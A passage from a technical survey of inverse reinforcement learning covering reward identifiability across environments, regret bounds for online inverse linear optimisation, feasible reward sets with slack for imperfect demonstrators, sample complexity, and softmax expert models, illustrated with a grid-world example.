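With values scaled to lie between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.1, this bound allows 48 mistakes for two weights and about 1,065 for ten, regardless of the number of states. Amin, Jiang and Singh also prove that an adversary can force a number of mistakes proportional to d·log(1/ε) by asking about one weight at a time, at the midpoint of its remaining range. The two bounds differ by roughly a factor of d.

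Researchers in optimisation study almost the same problem under the name inverse linear optimisation. In each round, the learner sees a new set of feasible options and recommends one. It then sees the option that maximises a fixed but unknown linear utility. The feasible set corresponds to the feature-expectation polytope of a new environment, and the utility vector to the weights. Researchers usually measure the learner's performance by its regret, the total utility lost by following its recommendations instead of choosing the optimal options.

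The known bounds on regret have fallen quickly. Bärmann and colleagues' early method had regret of order √T after T rounds. *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (Besbes and colleagues, 2021) reduced this to d⁴ log T with its ProjectedCones algorithm, and *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue and Tsuchiya, 2025) reduced it to d log T. Earlier methods with logarithmic regret had to store the region of candidate weights, which gains constraints every round. Sakaue and Tsuchiya's method doesn't, so its time per round stays the same as the rounds accumulate.

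In 2026 two groups removed the dependence on T and proved bounds of order d. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) then lowered the bound to order √d, for utility vectors and options of length at most one. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Suppose that each of d weights is either 1/√d or −1/√d, and that each of the first d rounds offers a choice between more and less of a new feature. A wrong guess adds 2/√d to the regret, and the learner guesses wrong half the time, so the regret after d rounds is √d on average. Sakaue and Tsuchiya's lower bound is proportional to d because they scale the problem differently.

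A learner can thus act for someone in an endless series of new environments and lose only a finite amount in total. For now this guarantee is mostly theoretical. Sakaue's bound is 2²¹√d, and the learner can lose at most 2 in one round, so with two weights the bound exceeds the largest possible loss for the first 1.4 million rounds. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of weights. The method of Cai and colleagues, one of the two with regret of order d, needs much less computation. Each round takes one optimisation, which here means computing one optimal policy, and about d² arithmetic operations.

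A learner can have low regret even when the cone is wide. Sakaue's learner chooses among the available options without ever selecting a weight vector. It compares the options in pairs and picks one at random, with probabilities that depend on past choices.

### How different must the environments be?

Identifying the reward itself is harder when every state and action has its own reward, because each environment's cone then contains a subspace of potential-shaping rewards. The intersection of two cones contains only the lines that lie in both, so a second environment helps most when its cone shares few lines with the first.

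Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments, or in the same environment under two different discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant. The experts they consider are entropy-regularised, which means they value randomness as well as reward and so take every action with nonzero probability. These probabilities show how much better one action is than another, so even a single environment leaves only potential shaping undetermined.

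Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "sufficiently different" into a test that a computer can run. If experts with the same reward r follow policies π₁ and π₂ in two environments, then

r = λ log π₁ + V₁ − γ₁P₁V₁ = λ log π₂ + V₂ − γ₂P₂V₂,

where λ measures the taste for randomness, P₁ and P₂ hold the transition probabilities, and V₁ and V₂ are unknown values, one per state. The second equality gives |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1. The rank cannot be higher because adding a constant to the reward never changes the policies in their never-ending tasks.

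Passing this test guarantees less when the experts only maximise reward. The two cones then have no line in common except the constant rewards, but their intersection can still be wide. For example, the two-colour cone in the original grid is 21.5° wide even though it contains no line.

Rolland and colleagues prove that demonstrations in any number of environments cannot fully identify the reward if part of the state evolves independently of everything else, like the weather in the earlier example. This holds even if the climate differs between environments.

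Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ask what an observer must know for a fitted reward to predict behaviour after the transition probabilities change. Their theorem applies to entropy-regularised experts and some similar ones, with or without safety limits. The rewards that fit the demonstrations all predict the same behaviour, for every transition law in any neighbourhood of the original one, however small, and every level of the safety limits, if and only if each equals the expert's reward up to a constant. The proof constructs two nearby transition laws that together reveal any other difference.

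A single environment therefore never meets this standard when each state and action has a free reward. Restricting the features can help. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that one environment identifies the reward exactly if no non-zero combination of the features can be built from potential shaping and the costs in the safety limits. The grid's two colours satisfy this condition, so an observer who knew λ and an entropy-regularised person's exact action probabilities could recover both weights from the original grid.

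The standard is demanding partly because it covers so many environments. An observer who knows that the person walks round in the original grid can predict their behaviour from the top right in the second grid just by finding out whether the ratio exceeds 3.786. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which two experts' behaviour is enough to find an optimal policy for a given third environment, even if the reward remains ambiguous.

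Two environments can pass a yes-or-no rank test while being almost identical, and small errors in the estimated policies can then cause large errors in the reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures how much the environments differ with principal angles, which extend the angle between two planes to higher dimensions. The first principal angle is always zero, because both environments leave constant rewards undetermined. The larger the second angle is, the better the recovered reward transfers to a new environment.

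### Choosing from a list of environments

Few experimenters can change an environment however they like, but many can choose one from a list. Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for this case. For each environment, it finds the smallest volume that any outcome would remove from the set of fitting rewards, then it picks the environment where this minimum is largest. In the grid, the second layout is guaranteed to remove only 6.7° of the 21.5° wedge. A slippery short cut with p = 0.36 has its threshold at a ratio of 5.27, in the middle of the wedge, so it removes half whichever route the person takes. Amin and Singh prove that if the best strategy can guarantee to remove a given volume in n experiments, the greedy rule comes within ε of that volume in at most n·ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is an upper bound on the initial volume.

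A test of the approach used 10-by-10 mazes in which the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best of more than a thousand combinations of maze and settings left an average error above 5 in the worst-estimated cell.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* bounds the loss of a learner that chooses environments from a list and sees only sampled trajectories. The experts are entropy-regularised, and the rewards are weighted sums of known features. The learner first goes through every environment on the list to get a rough estimate of the weights. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most information about directions in which the estimate is still uncertain. The largest loss over the list falls roughly in inverse proportion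 to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the length of the list. In an environment outside the list, some loss may remain however many demonstrations the learner sees, because the best policy there can depend on weights that cannot be learned from the listed environments.

In one experiment, the learner chose among ten randomly generated environments that differed to varying degrees. After 100 demonstrations, the largest loss over 1,000 new environments was 0.244 for a learner that stayed in one environment, 0.196 for one that took the ten in turn, and 0.165 for an earlier design method by Buening and colleagues. The new method's largest loss was 0.136, or 0.126 when it skipped the initial pass through all the environments, even though the guarantee depends on that pass. When all ten environments revealed the same information, choosing between them made no difference.

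Designers can also combine new environments with other kinds of feedback. The learner in *CRED* (2026) chooses an environment, generates two trajectories there and asks a person which is better. The same path can cross different terrain in different environments, so the choice of environment affects which weights the person's answer can help identify.

An environment in which the expert cannot succeed is sometimes the most informative. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested a learner on 100 mazes. When the learner skipped the initial round, it needed only 20 demonstrations to match what taking the mazes in turn achieved with 100. The full method, which includes that round, caught up after about 60. Without the initial round, the learner often chose mazes whose goals were walled off. An entropy-regularised expert moves completely at random in such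 a maze, which shows that all the cells within reach are equally good. An expert who only maximises reward could always turn left there, since every move is equally good, so the same maze might reveal nothing.

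## What becomes of the cone when demonstrations are imperfect or only sampled?

A single mistake can shrink the cone to just the zero weights. Suppose a person starts in the grid's top-right cell a hundred times and walks round on 99 of those trips. On the other trip they set off along the bottom row but then turn up through the grey cell, which gives totals of (3.37, 0.73). The average is about (4.088, 0.007), which is just inside the feature-expectation polygon, so only the zero weights make it optimal. Yet if the person's weights are (−1, −3), the mistake loses them only 0.015 per trip on average.

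### An expert within ε of optimal

The obvious repair is to let the expert fall short of the best policy by some amount ε:

w·(μ_E − μ) ≥ −ε for every μ in the polytope.

If the demonstrated policy is the walk round from the top-right cell, this gives three inequalities:

5.905w0 ≤ ε, 0.9w1 ≤ 2.285w0 + ε and 9w1 ≤ 3.095w0 + ε.

The third inequality compares walking round with staying in the grey cell forever. It is redundant when ε is zero, because those two corners of the polygon aren't neighbours, but it can matter when ε is positive. For ε = 1, the weights (0, 0.5) satisfy the first two inequalities but violate the third, because staying in the grey cell would earn 4.5 more than walking round.

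These inequalities have a constant term, so the set is no longer a cone. With ε = 0.5, the weights (−1, −2) fit because walking round falls short by 0.485, but (−2, −4) do not, because doubling the weights doubles the shortfall to 0.97. The weights (1, −3) do not fit either, with a shortfall of 5.905, but scaling them down to (0.05, −0.15) reduces it to 0.295, and they fit. Every direction fits if the weights are small enough, so the observer learns nothing about direction without first fixing the scale.

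If the weights must have length 1, a slack of 0.1 widens the wedge from 21.5° to 24.8°, and a slack of 0.5 widens it to 38.1°. For the person who slipped once in a hundred trips, a slack of 0.0073 restores the whole wedge and widens it by less than 0.1°.

It also matters whether the slack is allowed in one-step checks or in comparisons of whole policies. Checking one-step changes in every state is equivalent to checking whole policies when there is no slack, but a policy that passes every one-step check to within ε can still lose up to ε/(1 − γ) in total, which is 10ε when γ = 0.9. The grid reaches this limit under the weights (1, −3), where pushing against the wall once gains 0.59 and pushing forever gains 5.9.

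Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, used the relaxed set for linear rewards and called it the consistent reward polytope. They limited each weight to between −1 and 1, which keeps the set convex but doesn't exclude the all-zero weights. To test a candidate w, their program computes the best policy under w and compares its value with that of the expert's policy. If the expert's value is lower by more than ε, the best policy gives an inequality that w violates. Several experts can contribute inequalities, each with their own slack and environment.

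Huang and colleagues' agent chooses the policy whose reward is highest under the worst weights in the set, rather than trying to find the true weights. In one example, an expert takes a route worth 100 under one reward and 70 under another, while a second route is worth 90 under both. With ε = 25, both rewards fit the demonstration, so the agent takes the second route. This caution helps with unfamiliar features. In their experiment, the expert's 10-by-10 grid had four types of terrain, and the agent's 50-by-50 grid had a fifth. The demonstrations put no limit on the fifth weight, so the worst-case weights gave that terrain a very low reward and the agent avoided it.

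The same caution can make the agent depart from the expert's choice even in a situation the expert demonstrated. In the grid with ε = 0.5, the worst weights are about (−0.61, −1). Under these weights, cutting through grey is worth −2.01 and walking round it is worth −2.51, so the agent would cut through where the expert walked round.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

A second demonstrator who behaves differently can narrow the set again. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) give the example of a racing team that can watch its test drivers and young talents as well as its professionals. They assume that one expert is optimal and that each of the others loses at most a known amount ξ from any state. In the grid, suppose one person walks round optimally and another cuts through, losing at most 0.1 under weights of length 1. The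 first person's route implies that grey is at least 2.539 times as bad as white, and the second person's implies that it can't be much worse than that, which shrinks the wedge from 21.5° to 2.3°.

When every state and action has its own reward, the fitting rewards keep the form given earlier, with a free number V(s) for each state and a penalty for each action the optimal expert avoids. Poiani and colleagues prove that each suboptimal expert adds one linear constraint per starting state, which caps that expert's expected sum of discounted penalties from that state at ξ. A suboptimal expert is therefore informative only if it takes actions that the optimal expert avoids. If both experts are deterministic, the penalty on each such action is at most ξ. Without the suboptimal expert, the limit for rewards between 0 and 1 would be 1/(1 − γ), or 10 in the grid. The numbers V(s) do not appear in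 these constraints, so suboptimal experts cannot reduce the ambiguity from potential shaping.

The extra information requires more data. If a suboptimal expert randomises, an action it rarely takes gives only a loose limit on the penalty, and the observer needs many samples to estimate how often the expert takes it.

Kim and colleagues do not assume that any demonstrator is optimal. Each demonstrator k has a declared slack ε_k, and the joint set contains the rewards under which every demonstrator's return is within ε_k of the best achievable. One linear program describes this set. Its variables are a reward r and a value v(s) for each state. It requires that v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every state and action, and that v at the start exceeds each demonstrator's return by at most ε_k. The same v works for all the demonstrators because the best achievable value depends only on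 the reward.

The grid shows what such combinations can do:

| Demonstrators from the top right | Slack | Weights of length 1 that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Walks round | 0 | 21.5° |
| Walks round | 0.5 | 38.1° |
| Walks round, cuts through | 0 and 0.1 | 2.3° |
| Walks round, cuts through | 0.5 and 0.5 | 23.5° |
| Cuts through, stays put | 0.13 and 1.87 | a single direction |

In the last row no demonstration is optimal, yet the weights are fully determined. If the true weights are (−1, −3), scaled to length 1, then cutting through loses 0.13 and staying put loses 1.87. Someone who loses at most 0.13 by cutting through must dislike grey at most three times as much as white, and losing at most 1.87 by staying put means disliking it at least three times as much, so the ratio is exactly three. The weights are determined only because the slacks equal the true losses. With looser slacks of 0.5 and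 2.5, all weights in a 14.2° arc fit, including some that make cutting through the best policy.

A new demonstrator shrinks the joint set exactly when some reward already in the set gives that demonstrator a shortfall greater than its declared slack. This is easy to state but requires a search over the whole set, so Kim and colleagues' Theorem 3.5 gives a simpler sufficient condition. Let Z be the set of state-action pairs that the earlier demonstrators visited, and let α be the share of the new demonstrator's discounted time spent outside Z. The set shrinks if

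ε′ < α/|Z|,

where ε′ is the new demonstrator's slack. To prove it, they construct a reward that pays 1/|Z| for every pair in Z and nothing elsewhere. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, and the newcomer loses α/|Z|, so the new constraint excludes it. The condition is strict because the rewards must add up to one, which makes each of them small. A slack of 0.1, the value in Kim and colleagues' experiments, can meet it only if the earlier demonstrators visited fewer than ten pairs.

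They also bound how far the joint set can stray from the rewards that make the true optimal policy optimal, measured by that policy's largest shortfall under any reward in the set. The first bound applies when the demonstrators are collectively good. For any weighted mixture of them, the largest shortfall is at most the mixture's average slack plus the distance between its occupancy measure and the optimal policy's. The mixture that minimizes this sum gives the tightest bound.

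The second bound works even if all the demonstrators are poor. Take any reward r̃ under which the optimal policy falls short by more than δ. Suppose there is a correct reward r′ and a demonstrator k such that

- under r′, demonstrator k falls short by between ε_k − δ and ε_k
- moving from r′ to r̃ raises the optimal policy's return by more than it raises demonstrator k's.

Demonstrator k's shortfall under r̃ is then more than δ + 0 + (ε_k − δ) = ε_k, so the joint set excludes r̃. If this holds for every such r̃, the largest shortfall is at most δ. The last row of the table is an example. But an observer can't check the conditions directly, because they refer to the unknown optimal policy.

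Kim and colleagues compared their method with a maximum-entropy learner, which assumes that demonstrators choose better actions more often and finds the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. They tested both on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals. A demonstrator who did not know about a portal acted as if it were not there. In one series, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. The table shows the optimal policy's average shortfall under the learned reward, over 20 random maps.

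| | Feasible set, 1 demonstrator | Feasible set, 20 | Maximum entropy, 1 | Maximum entropy, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing knowledge | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second row is more striking because none of its demonstrators was good. Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to their second bound, but that bound requires nearly exact slacks, and they gave every demonstrator a slack of 0.1 regardless of its actual loss. The measure is also one-sided, because a constant reward would score a perfect zero. Their method avoids constant rewards by choosing the reward in the joint set that most favours the demonstrators over a deliberately bad baseline policy.

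That baseline makes their language-model experiment harder to interpret. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to score answers to arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five artificial demonstrators named one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The trained model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool in 70% of cases on average, rising from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy model did so in 32%. But the baseline answers in Kim and colleagues' method had "unknown" in place of every tool, so its training data marked that word as bad, while the maximum-entropy model's training data contained it mostly in answers to imitate. The experiment does not separate the effect of the baseline from that of the slack constraints.

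Kim and colleagues make a clearer argument for slack with a small two-action example. One demonstrator nearly always takes the right action and has a small slack. Many others always take the wrong one and have a slack of 1, which excludes nothing because no policy can lose more than 1. These demonstrators therefore don't affect the joint set, however many there are. With enough of them, a maximum-entropy learner concludes that the wrong action is better, even if it treats them as less reliable. The example assumes that the slacks are known. When they aren't, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous values and lowering them gradually while checking the results on held-out data.

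### How many samples does the exact set take?

Even when the expert is optimal, the observer may be uncertain because it sees only a sample of the expert's choices. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed to learn the exact set of consistent rewards can grow in proportion to the number of states. This holds even if the rewards and transitions are linear in a few known features, the expert never randomises, and the observer can ask for the expert's action in any state.

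The one-feature example from the section on features shows why. If the expert takes the first action in every state, all non-negative weights fit, but if it makes an exception in one state, only a weight of zero fits. Suppose the observer must be right 95% of the time in both cases. When it finds no exception, it must nearly always report the larger set, so in the second case it needs at least a 90% chance of finding the exception. The exception could be in any state, so the observer must ask about at least 90% of them. Linear features do not help, because they restrict the rewards and the transitions but not the expert's policy.

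In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues extend the lower bound to suboptimal experts, but slack makes the bound much less worrying. With 1,000 equally likely states, weights between −1 and 1 and a slack of 0.1, the weights that fit run from −0.1 to 1 without the exception and from −0.1001 to 1 with it. An observer has to look for the exception only if they need to know the boundary to within about 0.0001.

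The dependence on the number of states also disappears if the observer already knows the expert's policy everywhere and has to learn only how the environment works. For tasks of H steps with d features, Lazzati and colleagues' 2024 algorithm then needs at most about

(H⁵d/ε²)·(d + log(1/δ))

practice episodes to learn the set to within ε with probability 1 − δ, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

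Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also assume a known policy, but they look for just one reward that fits it. They treat each row of Ng and Russell's matrix as a point and check where the origin lies relative to the points' convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. If the origin is inside the hull, only the zero reward fits. If it is on the boundary, nonzero rewards also fit, but none makes the policy strictly optimal. If it is outside, at least one reward makes the policy strictly optimal.

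The boundary case cannot be resolved with sampled transitions, since the smallest error can push the origin to either side. In the outside case there is a margin β, the largest number such that some reward whose absolute values sum to 1 satisfies every inequality by at least β. Komanduru and Honorio's method finds the reward with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfies all the estimated inequalities by at least 1. They prove that this reward also satisfies the true inequalities if no entry of the estimated matrix is off by more than β/2. If the errors are at most e, dividing the best-margin reward by β − e gives a reward that satisfies the estimated inequalities by at least 1, so the absolute values of the method's reward sum to at most 1/(β − e). The errors can then lower its margin of 1 by at most e/(β − e), which is no more than 1 when e ≤ β/2, so the true inequalities still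 hold.

For the grid's two colour weights, β is 0.156. The method picks the direction (−1, −3.2), which is well inside the wedge, and tolerates errors of up to 0.078. If the person tosses a coin between the two routes, β is zero and no finite sample is enough.

In Komanduru and Honorio's analysis, the number of samples of the environment grows with (m²/β²)·log(nk) for n states and k actions, where m is the largest number of states that one action can lead to. This logarithmic growth does not contradict Lazzati and colleagues' lower bound, which counts samples of an unknown policy instead.

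### Scoring rewards instead of accepting or rejecting them

A rare exception barely changes the expert's shortfall under a given reward. Lazzati and colleagues score rewards by this shortfall instead of by yes-or-no membership. In their 2024 example, a person values a muffin at 1, cake at 0.99 and soup at −1, and therefore always eats the muffin. A reward that swaps the values of muffin and cake has a shortfall of 0.01. One that gives −1 to muffin and cake and 1 to soup has a shortfall of 2. The exact set excludes both rewards, though the first is almost right.

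The rewards with a score of at most Δ form the relaxed set from the start of this section, so their scale matters here too. Lazzati and colleagues limit the size of the rewards, which prevents large scores but still favours small rewards. Mistakes about options that the expert never takes also don't affect the score. For example, a reward of 0.99 for muffin, −1 for cake and 1 for soup also scores 0.01.

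The score is the difference between the best achievable value and the expert's value, and a learner can estimate each separately. It estimates the expert's value by averaging the reward along the recorded trajectories. With linear rewards, this requires only the average feature totals, and about H³d/ε² trajectories are enough, regardless of the number of states. To estimate the best achievable value, the learner first explores the environment thoroughly enough to plan for any reward it is later given. This exploration takes about as many episodes as the bound for a known policy. Lazzati and colleagues call the resulting algorithm CATY-IRL.

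With high probability, all the estimated scores are within ε of the true ones. If the learner accepts every reward with an estimated score of at most ε, it accepts every reward in the exact set and none with a true score above 2ε. The learner classifies one reward at a time, so it never has to list the set, which contains infinitely many rewards. For finite problems without features, Lazzati and colleagues prove that no method can explore with substantially fewer episodes.

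*Reward Compatibility* extends the score to experts whose loss lies between two known limits. A reward's score is then the distance between the expert's loss under that reward and this range. A positive lower limit usefully excludes the zero reward, under which every policy has zero loss, but it can also split the set of compatible weights in two. Suppose an expert takes the first action in one of two equally likely states and the second action in the other, and the only feature marks the first action. The expert's loss is half the absolute value of the weight. If the observer knows that the loss is between 0.1 and 0.2, the weight is either between 0.2 and 0.4 or between −0.4 and −0.2. The 2025 paper also adapts the method to learners that can't explore and have only a fixed set of recordings.

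### Experts who randomise

Slack limits how much an expert loses but says nothing about which mistakes it makes. The softmax rule, which the entropy-regularised experts of the previous section follow, is a much stronger assumption. These experts maximise reward plus λ times the randomness of their choices, so they take better actions more often. Kim and colleagues state the equations for their maximum-entropy baseline. With λ as the weight on randomness, they are

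Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ).

Taking the logarithm of the last line and substituting for Q gives the formula that Rolland and colleagues applied to two environments:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Every choice of the numbers V(s) gives a reward that fits. Substituting that reward into the first equation gives Q(s, a) = V(s) + λ log π(a | s), and the second equation then holds because the probabilities in each state add up to 1.

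The formula for an optimal expert who visits every state included an unknown penalty, of zero or more, for each untaken action. Here the formula is the same except that −λ log π(a | s) replaces the penalty, and the observer can calculate this term from how often the expert takes the action. The cone loses its rays and becomes the subspace of potential-shaping rewards, shifted by λ log π. In the grid, with a separate reward for each action, a cone with a five-dimensional subspace and 15 rays becomes a five-dimensional flat. Unless the expert acts completely at random, the flat misses the origin, so the zero reward no longer fits.

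Under this assumption, mistakes give information about the weights. Take λ = 0.25 and a softmax person with weights (−1, −3). In the top-right cell they go down 72% of the time, go left into the grey cell 11% of the time and push against each of the two walls 9% of the time. A person with weights (−1, −10) goes left less than once in a hundred billion visits. Fifty visits are enough to tell these two people apart, which no number of optimal demonstrations in this grid could do. But the method stops working in practice when the penalty for a mistake is very large. Weights of (−1, −10) and (−1, −12) predict different frequencies, but both people enter the grey cell from there too rarely for anyone to observe it. If the observer doesn't know λ, the frequencies determine only the ratio w/λ, because doubling both w and λ leaves the behaviour unchanged.

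Much of the case for the softmax rule is mathematical. The rule follows from a taste for randomness, but it also describes a person who misjudges each action's value by an independent random error and picks the action that looks best, provided the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped. The rule also makes definite, testable predictions. In the grid, the action frequencies in five cells give 15 independent ratios, and the two colour weights must fit all of them.

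Some of these predictions are implausible. Under the softmax model, a person in the top-right cell wastes 18% of their moves pushing against walls, partly because there are two walls to push against. Removing one of those two useless actions would halve the figure to 9%, even though it would change nothing the person could want.

The rule also assumes that errors are random and become rarer the more reward they lose. Kim and colleagues' portal experiment violates this assumption. A demonstrator who doesn't know about a portal misses it every time, however much it would help, and a softmax learner treats the consistent detour as evidence that it is the better route. This is probably why the maximum-entropy learner learned almost nothing more from 20 such demonstrators than from one, even though the 20 between them knew every portal.
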